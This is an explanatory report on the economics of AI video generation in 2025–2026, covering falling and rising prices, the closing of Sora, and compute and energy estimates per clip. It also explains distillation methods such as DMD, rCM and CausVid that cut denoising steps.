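The last three rows all end with FLUX 3 Max. At the 1180 level, its October rating is only 11 points above the converted minimum, with a margin of error of 15 points. If its rating were actually below the minimum, the cheapest qualifying model would be MiniMax H3 at $4.80, and the yearly rate would drop to 1.7-fold. At the 1060 level, no model on the October board other than FLUX 3 Max was as cheap as Grok Imagine had been in January.

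The text-to-video boards provide independent evidence that prices fell. In November, Pika H3 Flex cost $2.10 a minute and was rated 124 points above Kling 3.0 Pro. On the June board, the cheapest model rated at least as high as Kling 3.0 Pro was Kling 3.0 Omni Pro, released in February at $16.80 a minute, eight times the price of Pika H3 Flex. An eightfold fall over nine months implies a 16-fold yearly fall. But a model with a 15-point lead would win only about 52% of blind votes, and lowering the minimum rating by 15 points admits Grok Imagine, released in January at $4.20 a minute, which reduces the yearly fall to 2.3-fold.

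The results vary this much because similarly rated models sell at very different prices. Veo 3.1 costs five times as much as Veo 3.1 Lite but is rated only 16 points higher. When the minimum rating is set just above a cheap model's rating, that model is excluded, so the starting price is high and the later fall looks large.

As of 2026, prices seem to be falling two- to eightfold a year. Most of the estimates are in that range. Google's prices also fit, having fallen from $0.40 to $0.07 in about 13 months, or fivefold a year, although this compares a premium model with a later "Flash" model. The lowest and highest estimates depend on a few rating points. The two-to-eightfold range itself comes from less than a year of data, and a single new model could change it. The starting prices are also uncertain, since a mid-2026 board does not record what a model cost on its release date. Grok Imagine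 is an exception, because *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives the same $4.20 as its launch price.

Quality at a fixed price also improved. Grok Imagine in January and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in November both cost $0.07 per second of 720p video. The original Omni Flash was rated 106 points above Grok Imagine. If the new version is no worse than the original, voters would prefer it to Grok Imagine about 65% of the time.

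The price of 1080p video from highly ranked models also fell late in the year. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 cost $0.20 a second in October. MAGI-2 arrived in November at $0.08, about a seventh of the $0.569 that ByteDance charged for Seedance 2.5. The evidence is mixed on whether MAGI-2 matches Seedance in quality. Liberty Times reports that it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis image-to-video board, with a score close to Seedance's. But in a blind test by the video platform Higgsfield, it won only 39% of its direct comparisons with Seedance, which corresponds to an Elo rating about 78 points lower.

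List prices also leave out failed attempts, which may have become much rarer. *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), cites a brokerage's estimate that up to 90% of first attempts with Seedance 2.0 succeed, against an earlier industry average of about 20%. If these figures are right, the average number of attempts per usable clip has fallen from 5 to 1.1, which makes each usable clip about 4.5 times cheaper on top of any price cut. But 90% is a best case, and buyers may define success differently from the brokerage. A saving this large also cannot be repeated, because even a model that never failed would reduce the number of attempts only from 1.1 to 1.

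### Prices that went up

LTX, from Lightricks, is the clearest case of a product line getting more expensive. LTX-2 Fast cost $2.40 a minute and LTX-2.5 Fast costs $7.80. The middle version, LTX-2.3 Fast, went from $2.40 in August to $3.60 in November under the same name. Buyers do get higher-rated video for the higher price. On the newer text-to-video board, LTX-2.5 Fast leads LTX-2.3 Fast by 103 points, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* shows a lead of 80 with a starting image. But Pika H3 Flex is rated 185 points above LTX-2.5 Fast and costs about a quarter as much, so Lightricks' price increase did not raise the lowest price at which buyers could get LTX-2.5 Fast's quality.

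*涨价与降价并存*, by the journalist Cheng (程, 2026), reports that ByteDance raised prices for one group of customers and cut them for another. The day after OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, ByteDance's video app Jimeng raised the charge for a 15-second clip from 45 credits to 120. It also withdrew a discount for premium members, then restored it within 12 hours after complaints. On 3 April it began selling a place at the front of the queue for 210 credits per 15-second clip. On 8 April it cut the credits in its monthly plans, from 15,000 to 6,160 on the top tier, and reduced its introductory discount.

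One creator calculated that a 15-second clip cost 0.65 yuan before the changes and up to 5.03 yuan afterwards, including the queue fee. Customers who were least willing to wait therefore paid 7.7 times as much as before, and others paid less. Cheng attributes the increases to a shortage of computing power. On the first day Seedance 2.0 was open to all users, the queue reached eight to ten hours, and some people waited a full day.

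On 15 June ByteDance introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini for businesses at about 0.5 yuan a second for 720p video (around 7 cents, at seven yuan to the dollar), half the price of the standard model. But its next flagship, Seedance 2.5, costs 52% more per million tokens than Seedance 2.0 for the same type of 720p clip (70 yuan, up from 46), according to TMTPost.

Competitors cut prices over the same months. Kling gave higher-tier members in China 20% off from April to June. When Alibaba released HappyHorse 1.1 in June, it charged 25% less for 1080p video than it had for version 1.0. According to TMTPost, the wider price war began with MiniMax H3 in July.

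Promotional prices can make a price war look more drastic than it is. Vidu Q4 Preview launched on 8 October at "from 0.09 yuan" a second, but that was the lowest introductory offer. The ordinary price for businesses using the programming interface (API) was about 0.6 yuan a second for 720p video made from a starting image, about 5% less than the 0.63 yuan for the previous model, Vidu Q3 Pro.

### The closing of Sora

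OpenAI released Sora 2 and a new app on 30 September 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). On 24 March 2026 it said it would close the service. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API.

OpenAI said it was closing Sora to put its computing power to other uses. A spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* said the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the Sora team would continue research on simulating the physical world for robotics. Chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the closure would free resources for the company's next AI models (MacRumors, *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* identifies coding tools and business customers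 as the priorities.

Demand was another factor. CBS News cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sora was losing popularity. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) says the service used significant compute while every leading AI company was short of processing power. A product that is losing users and needs many chips is an obvious candidate for closure, even if each clip sells for slightly more than it costs to generate.

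Sora 2's list price did not indicate that the app would close. Artificial Analysis still listed the model at $0.10 a second in June, after the closure. OpenAI may not have abandoned video permanently, since The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October on a plan to bring Sora back.

Closures also complicate a price trend. When the cheapest suitable model disappears, a buyer who depended on it may have to pay more, although no seller has raised a price. By contrast, TrustList reports that buyers using Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pay less from 3 December, because Google sends their requests to version 1.2 and charges the lower rate.

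### Why price and cost can differ

**Subsidies.** Jimeng's subscribers had been paying 0.65 yuan for 15 seconds, or about 0.04 yuan a second. Even the highest price after the increases, 0.34 yuan a second, was only a third of the business price of the standard Seedance 2.0, which was about 1 yuan a second. If the clips came from the same model at a similar resolution, ByteDance was either selling to subscribers very cheaply or earning a large margin from businesses. Unused credits may explain some of the gap, because subscribers who let credits expire pay more for each clip they make. Either way, the eightfold rise is poor evidence about cost, because a company can raise a price that much by withdrawing a subsidy while the cost of making a clip stays the same or falls.

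**Margins.** A company can charge well above cost for a model that customers strongly prefer. This may explain the price of Seedance 2.5, though the price could also reflect a larger model. Prices sometimes differ widely within one family. In October, FLUX 3 cost $17.40 a minute, while FLUX 3 Max at 720p cost $2.55 and had a rating 52 points higher. The lower resolution probably accounts for only part of this sevenfold difference.

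Running a video model uses chips that could be doing other work. Suppose an hour on a chip costs its owner $2.31, the SemiAnalysis estimate for a GB300, and could bring in $4 from video or $10 from coding tools (both revenue figures are invented). Selling video would more than cover the chip's cost but give up $6 of revenue. The company then has reason to raise its video price or leave the market, even if video generation is becoming more efficient. OpenAI gave similar reasoning for closing Sora.

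**Price wars.** A company that has already paid for its chips loses money while they sit idle, so it may accept any price that covers electricity and other running costs. It may also sell at a loss for a while to win customers. Competitors can match each other's prices even if their costs differ. By October, Kling's API prices in China were 0.9 yuan a second for 720p and 1.2 yuan for 1080p, the same as the list prices Alibaba had set for HappyHorse 1.1 in June.

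Cheng argues that computing costs will soon stop the price war, and that 0.5 yuan (7 cents) a second was already close to the limit in July. FLUX 3 Max was selling for 4.25 cents a second by October, which is evidence against that figure, although the price could have been below cost.

The open model Wan2.1-14B suggests roughly what the limit might be. At SemiAnalysis' rates for a GB300, the original version costs 6 to 14 cents per second of 720p video, which makes Cheng's estimate seem sensible. Wu and colleagues' accelerated version costs only 0.05 to 0.12 cents per second. Even Agnes charges half a cent per second, at least four times as much.

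The comparison shows that a very low price is not proof of a subsidy, because an efficient method can cost even less. It does not prove that Agnes makes a profit. Commercial models add sound and often make longer clips than Wan does, at a higher frame rate. A seller also pays for idle chips. If the chips are in use only half the time, the chip cost of each clip doubles.

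## Estimating the compute and energy behind a clip

Companies that sell AI video publish their prices but almost never disclose how much compute or energy it takes to generate a clip. The Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy, asked all the leading developers for data while preparing *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026) and got no substantive responses.

Without such data, estimates can differ tenfold. Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advert of 2025 used 70,000 generated clips, according to its creators. The Carbon Trust cites an estimate that the advert took 70 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 27 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It then changes a few assumptions and gets 2.6 tonnes. Almost all of the difference comes from the energy per clip, which is 1,000 watt-hours (Wh) in the first estimate and 90 Wh in the second.

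### Three ways to estimate the cost

One way to estimate a clip's compute is to count the FLOP from the model's architecture, using the formula given earlier, and then divide by the speed a chip is likely to sustain to get the chip time. This requires the model's size, the number of latent tokens and the number of passes, all of which are usually guesses for a closed model.

Another method is to run the model on a known chip and time it. This measures compute in chip-seconds without assuming a utilization rate, but it is possible only with models that anyone can download.

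The last is to measure the electricity that the chip draws while it generates the clip. Energy and run time are closely linked:

**energy = chip-seconds × average power**

Wan2.1-14B has a public architecture, so it is a good test of the first method. At the 30 to 63% utilization typical of large transformers on an H100, generating a five-second 720p clip should take 1,090 to 2,290 seconds and, at the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, use 210 to 450 Wh. The run by Delavande and colleagues took 1,875 seconds and used 360 Wh. Even when every dimension of the model is known, uncertainty about utilization alone makes the estimate vary by about a factor of two.

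Dividing a clip's reported energy by its generation time gives the average power, which can also reveal bad data. Delavande and colleagues' figures for Wan imply an average of 691 watts, just under an H100's maximum. Their figures for LTX-Video, 3.16 Wh in 9.7 seconds, imply about 1,170 watts. An H100 cannot draw that much, so either the time or the energy must be wrong.

### The Factorial Funds estimate for the first Sora

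The best-known early estimate came from an investment firm in March 2024, a month after OpenAI announced Sora. OpenAI had published neither the model's size nor its running cost. Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood* therefore started from DiT-XL, a published image model with 675 million parameters, and scaled it up:

1. One pass of DiT-XL over a 512 × 512 image takes 524 billion FLOP.
2. Sora might have 20 billion parameters, about 30 times as many.
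3. A one-minute clip at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. If Sora compresses time eightfold, 180 remain, so the cost is 180 times that of one image.
4. DiT-XL takes 250 denoising steps, and Sora might take the same number.

Multiplying these together gives the compute for a one-minute clip:

524 × 10⁹ × 30 × 180 × 250 ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

An H100 running at its full 989 trillion operations per second would finish in 716 seconds. That is 12 seconds of computing for each second of video, or about five minutes of video per H100-hour. Factorial Funds presented the five-minute figure as a maximum, because it assumes 100% utilization, and warned that its figures were highly uncertain. To estimate demand for chips, it assumed 50% utilization, which halves the output to two and a half minutes.

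Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high and others make it too low. Factorial Funds assumed 250 passes, while Wan2.1 takes 100. But multiplying the compute for one image by 180 treats the clip as 180 separate images, which leaves out the attention between them.

Suppose the assumed Sora groups its compressed points into 2 × 2 squares, as Wan does, and, to count attention, suppose it has Wan2.1-14B's width and number of layers. A one-minute clip then has about 184,000 latent tokens, and the FLOP formula gives 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per pass, 12 times the Factorial Funds figure. With 100 passes, an H100 could generate about one minute of video an hour at full utilization, or about 22 seconds at the 37% that Wan reached. These figures are for 512 × 512 frames. A 720p frame has 3.5 times as many pixels and would take more compute.

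Factorial Funds used its estimate to predict that AI video on TikTok and YouTube could require about 720,000 H100s at peak times. However, it added 8.5 million and 6.5 million minutes of video a day incorrectly, getting 10.7 million instead of 15 million. Correcting this raises the prediction to about a million H100s.

### Measured run times of open models

The table gives run times for open models at their full step counts. Delavande and colleagues timed every model on the H100, using the standard Hugging Face software without special acceleration. The A100 and GB300 times for Wan, given earlier, come from Zhang and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues.

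| Model | Released | Clip | Chip | Run time | Seconds of computing per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Aug 2024 | 480 × 720, 8 fps | H100 | 51 s | 8 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Aug 2024 | 480 × 720, 8 fps | H100 | 124 s | 20 |
| Mochi 1 preview | Oct 2024 | 480 × 848, 30 fps | H100 | 263 s | 94 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | Feb 2025 | 720 × 1280, 16 fps | H100 | 410 s | 81 |
| Wan2.1-14B | Feb 2025 | 720 × 1280, 16 fps | H100 | 1,875 s | 370 |
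| Wan2.1-14B | Feb 2025 | 720p, 16 fps | A100 | about 56 min | about 670 |
| Wan2.1-14B | Feb 2025 | 768 × 1280, 16 fps | GB300 | 489 s | 102 |
| LTX-Video 0.9.7 | May 2025 | 512 × 704, 24 fps | H100 | 9.7 s (doubtful) | 2 |

If LTX-Video's energy figure is right and its time is wrong, the clip took at least 16 seconds to generate, or about 3 seconds of computing per second of video. LTX-Video would still be the fastest model in the table. Delavande and colleagues also tested AnimateDiff, which made a 1.6-second clip in 0.68 seconds, but it uses only four denoising steps by default, so it isn't comparable to models running at full step count.

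Factorial Funds estimated that Sora could make at most five minutes of video per H100-hour. Wan2.1-14B makes just under ten seconds, about a thirtieth of that. CogVideoX-2B makes more than seven minutes, but its video is small and choppy, at eight frames per second. The estimate was therefore reasonable for a small model of 2024, but it put the compute far too low for a large model released a year later.

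Commercial services probably need much less time than this, because they use faster software and fewer passes.

### Energy per clip

Delavande and colleagues measured each model's energy use on 50 prompts, running each prompt twice to warm up and then five times for measurement. A clip used between 0.14 Wh (AnimateDiff) and 415 Wh (Wan2.1-14B), counting the energy used by the processor and memory as well as the GPU (the AI chip). The GPU accounted for more than 80% of the total in every case.

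Their run-time tests on the smaller Wan model, described earlier, also measured energy. Energy rose linearly with the number of denoising steps and roughly with the square of the number of tokens, which they varied by lengthening the clip from 4 to 100 frames or raising the resolution from 256 × 256 to 3520 × 1980. Multiplying the predicted run time by 700 watts predicted the energy with an average error of 1.9% when they varied the steps, 6.6% when they varied the length and 11.6% when they varied the resolution.

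This sensitivity probably explains why two measurements of the same model differ so much. Hugging Face's *How Much Power does a SOTA Open Video Model Use?*, from July 2025, gives 94 Wh of GPU energy for a Wan2.1-14B clip. Delavande and colleagues, also at Hugging Face, reported 360 Wh two months later. The FLOP formula implies that a five-second clip at 480p takes 26% as much compute as one at 720p. That share of 360 Wh is about 95 Wh, so the earlier test almost certainly used 480p.

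The most systematic measurements from 2026 agree with these. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured GPU energy on the H100 and its successor, the B200, and searched for the settings that used the least energy. On the B200, a clip took between 7 and 322 Wh. The highest figure was for Tencent's HunyuanVideo, which made 129 frames at 720p. Wan2.1-14B took roughly 80 Wh at 480p, close to Hugging Face's 94 Wh on the H100.

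Chung and colleagues compared the two chips under the same time limits and found that the newer one, the B200, used less energy for video in 11 of 14 comparisons, but the median saving was only 4%.

One widely quoted figure is much higher. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) cites MIT Technology Review's report that a five-second CogVideoX clip took 3.4 megajoules (944 Wh). That is nearly three times the highest result Chung and colleagues found for any model, including CogVideoX 1.5 at 768 × 1360, and 44 times what Delavande and colleagues measured for CogVideoX-5B at its smaller default size. A high resolution and inefficient settings may explain the difference, but the figure is not typical of AI video.

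There are only estimates for commercial models. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) uses one by Jegham and colleagues, who inferred the energy use of closed models from their likely architecture. They estimated that an eight-second 720p clip from ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 uses 102 Wh on an H100, which is equivalent to about 525 chip-seconds. Coignion and colleagues estimate an average of 24 Wh per clip across all AI video in 2026. Their average is lower mainly because they assume most clips resemble those on Sora's public feed, where 76% lasted five seconds and 80% were at 480p.

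| Clip | GPU energy | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX, 5 seconds | 944 Wh | Measurement cited in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* |
| Wan2.1-14B, 720p, H100 | 360 Wh | Measured by Delavande and colleagues |
| HunyuanVideo, 720p, B200 | 322 Wh | Measured by Chung and colleagues |
| Seedance 1.5, 720p, 8 seconds | 102 Wh | Estimate cited by Coignion and colleagues |
| Wan2.1-14B, probably 480p, H100 | 94 Wh | Measured by Hugging Face |
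| Wan2.1-14B, 480p, B200 | about 80 Wh | Measured by Chung and colleagues |
| Average clip, 2026 | 24 Wh | Modelled by Coignion and colleagues |

All of these figures count only the energy used by GPUs. When Coignion and colleagues add idle chips, other equipment, cooling, storage and the training of new models, the average rises from 24 to about 100 Wh. Without training, which accounts for a third of that total, the average is about 67 Wh, a better estimate of the energy needed to run a service. Comparing one study's GPU energy with another's total can therefore introduce an error of a factor of three or four, even if the models themselves don't differ.

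### The $1.30 clip and the $15 million day

In November 2025 Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated that a ten-second Sora 2 clip could cost OpenAI about $1.30. Forbes reported that OpenAI could be spending as much as $15 million a day on Sora videos. *OpenAI Is Reportedly Burning a Ludicrous Amount of Cash on Sora* (Tangermann) puts this at about $5 billion a year and notes that the estimate depends on chip prices, efficiency, and the numbers of users and videos.

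Dividing $15 million by $1.30 gives about 11.5 million clips a day. Coignion and colleagues give market rates for H100-class chips equivalent to between $2.16 and $7.92 an hour. At those rates, $1.30 buys 590 to 2,170 chip-seconds, or 59 to 217 chip-seconds per second of video for a ten-second clip. That range is plausible given the estimate of 66 for Seedance 1.5 and the measurement of 370 for unaccelerated Wan2.1-14B.

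The table starts from 11.5 million clips a day, 2,170 chip-seconds per clip and $2.16 per chip-hour. This is only one of the combinations that give $1.30 per clip. Each of the next five rows changes one assumption, and the last changes two. For simplicity, it ignores the extra attention computation that a ten-second clip needs compared with a shorter one.

| What changes | Cost per clip | Cost per day |
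|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.30 | $15 million |
| Chip time falls to 656 seconds, as efficient as Seedance 1.5 | $0.39 | $4.5 million |
| Chip time rises to 3,700 seconds, like unaccelerated Wan2.1-14B | $2.22 | $26 million |
| Chips cost $7.92 an hour | $4.77 | $55 million |
| Users make 3 million clips a day | $1.30 | $3.9 million |
| Users make 30 million clips a day | $1.30 | $39 million |
| 656 chip-seconds and 3 million clips | $0.39 | $1.2 million |

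The weakest assumption is the number of clips, 11.5 million a day. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Kotaku, Sora peaked at a million daily users and later fell below 500,000. Even at the peak, the average user would have had to make more than 11 clips a day. This was possible, since OpenAI allowed 30 free clips a day at the time, but most people open a video app to watch. Coignion and colleagues recorded an average of 61,000 new public clips a day on Sora's feed between February and April 2026. That count excludes private clips and drafts, and usage had fallen by then, but 11.5 million is almost 190 times as many.

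OpenAI's prices suggest that $1.30 per clip may also be too high. Tangermann reports that the company charged $4 for about ten extra clips, or 40 cents each. Its list price for developers was $0.10 a second, or $1.00 for ten seconds. If a clip cost $1.30, OpenAI was losing money on both. It may have accepted those losses, since Sora's head, Bill Peebles, called the economics "completely unsustainable" that October. However, most of the app's clips were free and would have lost money at any cost.

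The Wall Street Journal report, also covered by The Decoder, says that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. This figure deserves more weight than the $15 million estimate because it comes from a person familiar with the matter, while the estimate relies on a chain of assumptions. The two figures differ partly because a loss is cost minus revenue, and the $1 million may describe a later month with fewer users. But these differences alone are unlikely to explain a fifteenfold gap. The $15 million was most likely a large overestimate, mainly because it assumed too many clips.

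Some energy estimates rest on the same assumptions. *Every Sora AI video burns 1 Kilowatt hour and emits 466 grams*, by reclaimedsystems, derives its 1,000 Wh per clip from the cost figures in Forbes, without measuring energy. At 700 watts, the chip time that $1.30 buys would use between 115 and 420 Wh, depending on the hourly rate. Reaching 1,000 Wh requires assuming the lowest hourly rate and then more than doubling the energy to account for other equipment and cooling.

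### The newest models and a fixed quality

In the H100 measurements, the time large open models took to generate one second of video rose 18-fold in six months, from 20 seconds for CogVideoX-5B (August 2024) to 370 seconds for Wan2.1-14B (February 2025). Part of the increase is because Wan generates 5.3 times as many pixels per second of video. Most of the rest comes from its larger network and the attention needed for longer sequences of tokens.

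The compute needed for video of a given quality did not necessarily rise. Someone satisfied with CogVideoX-5B's output in 2024 could still run the same model with the same compute in 2025, or look for one that was just as good and needed less. Delavande and colleagues chose not to test quality, so their run times cannot show how the compute needed for a given quality changed.

A series built from the newest models also depends heavily on which ones it includes. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) cites prices of $9.64 a minute for Google's Omni 1.1 and $40.82 for Seedance 2.5, though the price paid for Seedance in the study, through the reseller Replicate, was $58.06. Both models were current in autumn 2026. A chart ending with Omni would show frontier video prices finishing much lower than one ending with Seedance.

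In Coignion and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, the GPU energy of an average clip rises from 24 to 214 Wh if clips keep getting longer and sharper, even with better chips and software, but falls to 10 Wh if length and resolution stay at their 2026 levels. The 10 Wh figure may be too low, because it implies that moving almost entirely to the B200 cuts energy per clip by about 35%. Chung and colleagues measured a cut of only 4%, which would bring the average clip down to about 15 Wh.

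## Savings from running the model fewer times

Wan2.1-14B makes 100 passes per clip. Distilled versions make three or four, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 25 to 33 on any chip. Wu and colleagues estimated how each change affects generation time on an RTX 5090. Dropping guidance halves the passes to 50 and cuts the time from 3,177 seconds to 1,591. Going from 50 passes to three then cuts it to 100 seconds. Faster passes and a smaller decoder account for the rest of their speedup.

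The time saved is easy to measure. It is much harder to tell whether the clips are still as good.

### Better solvers

The path from noise to a finished clip curves, so a long step in the direction the model predicts in one pass ends up off the path. Following a curve from its local directions alone is the standard problem of solving a differential equation numerically. The simplest method steps straight along each prediction, and its error shrinks in proportion to the step size. Higher-order methods combine several predictions to estimate how the path curves. With a second-order method, halving the step size cuts the error to about a quarter, so the same accuracy takes fewer steps.

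Most of the saving from running the model fewer times has already been made. Early image models, which followed *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), took about 1,000 steps. Faster solvers, including *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2021) and *DPM-Solver* (Lu and colleagues, 2022), reduced that number without retraining the model. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) reports that such solvers need 20 to 50 steps and that going much lower often ruins the picture. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that solvers alone still need more than ten.

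Wan's 50 steps already include this gain, because Wu and colleagues ran the original model with UniPC, a modern solver. Their baseline of 100 passes is therefore not artificially slow.

### Folding guidance into the model

Guidance adds a second pass to each step. Developers can remove it by training a student model to produce in one pass what the teacher produces by combining two. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (Meng et al., 2023) described this method, and developers now usually apply it in the same training run that reduces the number of steps.

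The user gives up some control in exchange for running the model fewer times. Zheng and colleagues trained their Wan students with a teacher whose guidance strength w was fixed at 5, which built that strength into the students' weights. Wu and colleagues run their students without the list of things to avoid that the original model takes.

### Training a student to take longer strides

The most direct form of distillation has the teacher generate many clips, then trains a student to turn each clip's starting noise into that clip in one pass. Every training example requires a full run of the teacher, and the mapping is hard to learn.

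Salimans and Ho's *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2022) halves the number of sampling steps in each round of training. The student learns to match two consecutive steps of the teacher in one step, then becomes the teacher for the next round. A 64-step model therefore reaches four steps after four rounds, though any errors the student picks up carry over to later rounds.

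Consistency training, which Song and colleagues introduced in *Consistency Models* (2023), avoids the rounds. The student looks at a partly noisy clip and guesses the finished one. Two neighbouring points on the same path lead to the same clip, so the two guesses should agree:

**consistency loss = average of w(t) × ‖f(x_t, t) − f\*(x_{t+Δ}, t + Δ)‖²**

As before, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished clip), and f is the student's prediction of the finished clip. The teacher takes one small step from x_t to x_{t+Δ}. The star marks a copy of the student that stays fixed during the update, and w(t) is a weight that depends on the noise level. At t = 1 no noise remains, so the correct output is the clip itself. Training spreads this correct output backwards, from nearly clean clips to pure noise.

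Once trained, the student model can turn noise into a clip in one pass. To use more passes, the program adds some noise back to the clip and runs the model again.

Errors spread backwards along with the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues trained student models of Wan with a refined version of this method that shrinks Δ to zero, and the resulting videos had blurry textures and objects that passed through one another. These flaws are easy to see because viewers notice when a shape changes between frames.

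### Matching the teacher's clips as a group

Consistency training and progressive distillation both make the student follow the teacher's path. Distribution matching distillation (DMD), from Yin and colleagues' 2023 paper, drops that requirement. A given piece of noise may lead to a different clip from the teacher's, as long as the student's clips as a group look like the teacher's. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) writes the objective as a sum over noise levels:

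**DMD loss = average over t of w(t) × KL(S_t ‖ T_t)**

**KL(S ‖ T) = average over the student's clips x of [log S(x) − log T(x)]**

S(x) is the probability that the student makes clip x, and T(x) is the probability that the teacher does. S_t and T_t are the same probabilities for clips with added noise. The loss is large when the student makes clips that the teacher would almost never make.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real video, but training needs only the direction in which to change each clip, and a diffusion model supplies that. The frozen teacher gives the direction towards clips it would make. A second network, trained continuously on the student's latest output, gives the direction towards clips the student already makes. The correction is the first direction minus the second. The noise is necessary because without it the student's clips and the teacher's may have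 nothing in common, which leaves the teacher's direction undefined.

The order of S and T in the formula determines which kinds of error are penalized most. In an invented example, a prompt asks for a car turning at a junction, and the teacher makes it turn left half the time and right half the time. One student always turns left. Another turns left 45% of the time, turns right 45% of the time, and 10% of the time makes a broken clip that the teacher produces once in a million. The first student's loss is log(1/0.5) = 0.69 and the second's is 1.06, so training with DMD favors the student that never turns right. Reversing the order, to KL(T ‖ S), gives the first student an infinite loss and the second a loss of 0.1. Zheng and colleagues describe consistency training as behaving like the reversed version. It keeps the variety but tolerates some bad clips.

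### Combining the two, and where to start

Zheng and colleagues' method, rCM, adds the two losses together:

**rCM loss = consistency loss + λ × DMD loss**

They tried four values of λ on Wan2.1-1.3B, from 0.001 to 1. Larger values gave cleaner clips with less variety, and they chose 0.01. *TurboDiffusion*, a system by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), uses rCM to cut Wan's 100 passes to three or four, and recommends four for consistently good results.

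For the first 200 to 1,000 iterations on Wan, rCM uses the consistency loss alone. DMD usually needs some preparation like this because the student starts as a copy of the teacher, which produces blurry clips when limited to three passes. The teacher's direction is unreliable for clips so unlike its training data, so the corrections are poor at the start, when the student's clips are worst.

A common remedy is to record some of the teacher's full runs first. The developers keep the few points in each run where the student must make a prediction, and train the student to jump from each point to the finished clip. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, used only 1,000 recorded runs to prepare a model called CausVid. The student scored 64.4 on frame quality with both this preparation and DMD, 60.6 with DMD alone, and 48.1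 with the preparation alone.

Wu and colleagues' results are less clear. Leaving out the recorded runs lowered their small student's VBench total from 82.72 to 82.49, less than the typical difference between seeds. But that student had already had another warm-up to adapt it to 4-bit arithmetic. Without either stage, the total fell to 81.67 and training was less stable. The software had to cap 55 of 200 updates because they were too large, compared with 20 for the prepared student.

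### From 1,000 steps to three

The results from before 2025 are history. They explain how the count fell, but most of them concern still images.

| Date | Work | Output | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ho, Jain and Abbeel | Images | about 1,000 |
| 2021–22 | Faster solvers, such as *DPM-Solver* | Images | 20–50 |
| 2022 | Salimans and Ho | Images | halved in each round |
| Nov 2023 | DMD, Yin and colleagues | Images | 1 |
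| Dec 2024 | CausVid, Yin and colleagues | 10-second video | 4, from 50 |
| Oct 2025 | rCM, Zheng and colleagues | 5-second video | 2–4, from 50 |
| Dec 2025 | TurboDiffusion, Zhang and colleagues | 5-second video | 3–4, from 50 |
| Nov 2026 | JetDiffusion, Wu and colleagues | 5-second video | 3, from 50 |

For video, almost all of the reduction in steps came at once. CausVid reached four steps in December 2024, and the best systems two years later take three. Those systems make progress by using larger models at higher resolution, but going from three steps to one would save at most another factor of three.

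Cutting the number of passes shortens generation by a smaller factor, because text encoding and decoding take the same time regardless of the number of passes. Zheng and colleagues' speeds for Wan2.1-1.3B on an H100 imply about 1 second per pass and 1.5 seconds for everything else. A clip takes 5.5 seconds with four passes and 2.5 seconds with one, so a fourfold cut in passes makes generation 2.2 times as fast. Zheng and colleagues also describe the one-pass clips as blurry.

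For newer methods, the number of steps may be a poor guide to compute. One method in the survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the student model a small network that makes several refinements after each pass of the large network. The method therefore takes more steps than it makes passes of the large network, and those passes use most of the compute.

### Clips that play while the model is still working

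In an ordinary video model, tokens also attend to later frames, so the viewer has to wait for the whole clip to finish before seeing the first frame. CausVid generates the clip in order, in chunks of 16 frames. Tokens in a chunk attend only to that chunk and earlier ones. CausVid stores the keys and values of finished chunks so that it does not have to recompute them for later chunks.

CausVid's teacher took 219 seconds on an H100 to make a ten-second clip at 352 × 640. The student showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then produced 9.4 frames a second. The clip plays slightly faster, at 12 frames a second, so playback would eventually catch up with generation.

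The wait fell by a factor of about 170, but the amount of video generated per chip-second rose only about 17-fold. The whole clip still takes about 13 seconds of chip time. Each chunk takes four denoising passes plus one more to store its keys and values.

Generating in order also introduces a new problem, because each chunk builds on earlier ones and a small flaw can grow until the picture is badly distorted. A model trained only to continue real footage hasn't been trained to correct its own errors. CausVid reduced the problem by training its model with a teacher model that processes the whole clip at once. Its quality stayed steady for about 30 seconds, and a 14-minute example was slightly overexposed.

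Self Forcing, by Huang and colleagues (2025), trains the student on its own output. As *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains, the student generates a chunk, stores its keys and values, generates the next chunk from them and so on, and DMD then corrects the whole sequence. Tracing errors back through earlier chunks would take too much memory, so training corrects each chunk separately and treats the earlier ones as fixed. According to *Solaris* (2026), training also stops the denoising at a randomly chosen noise level and uses the student's prediction at that point, so memory use does not grow with the number of denoising steps.

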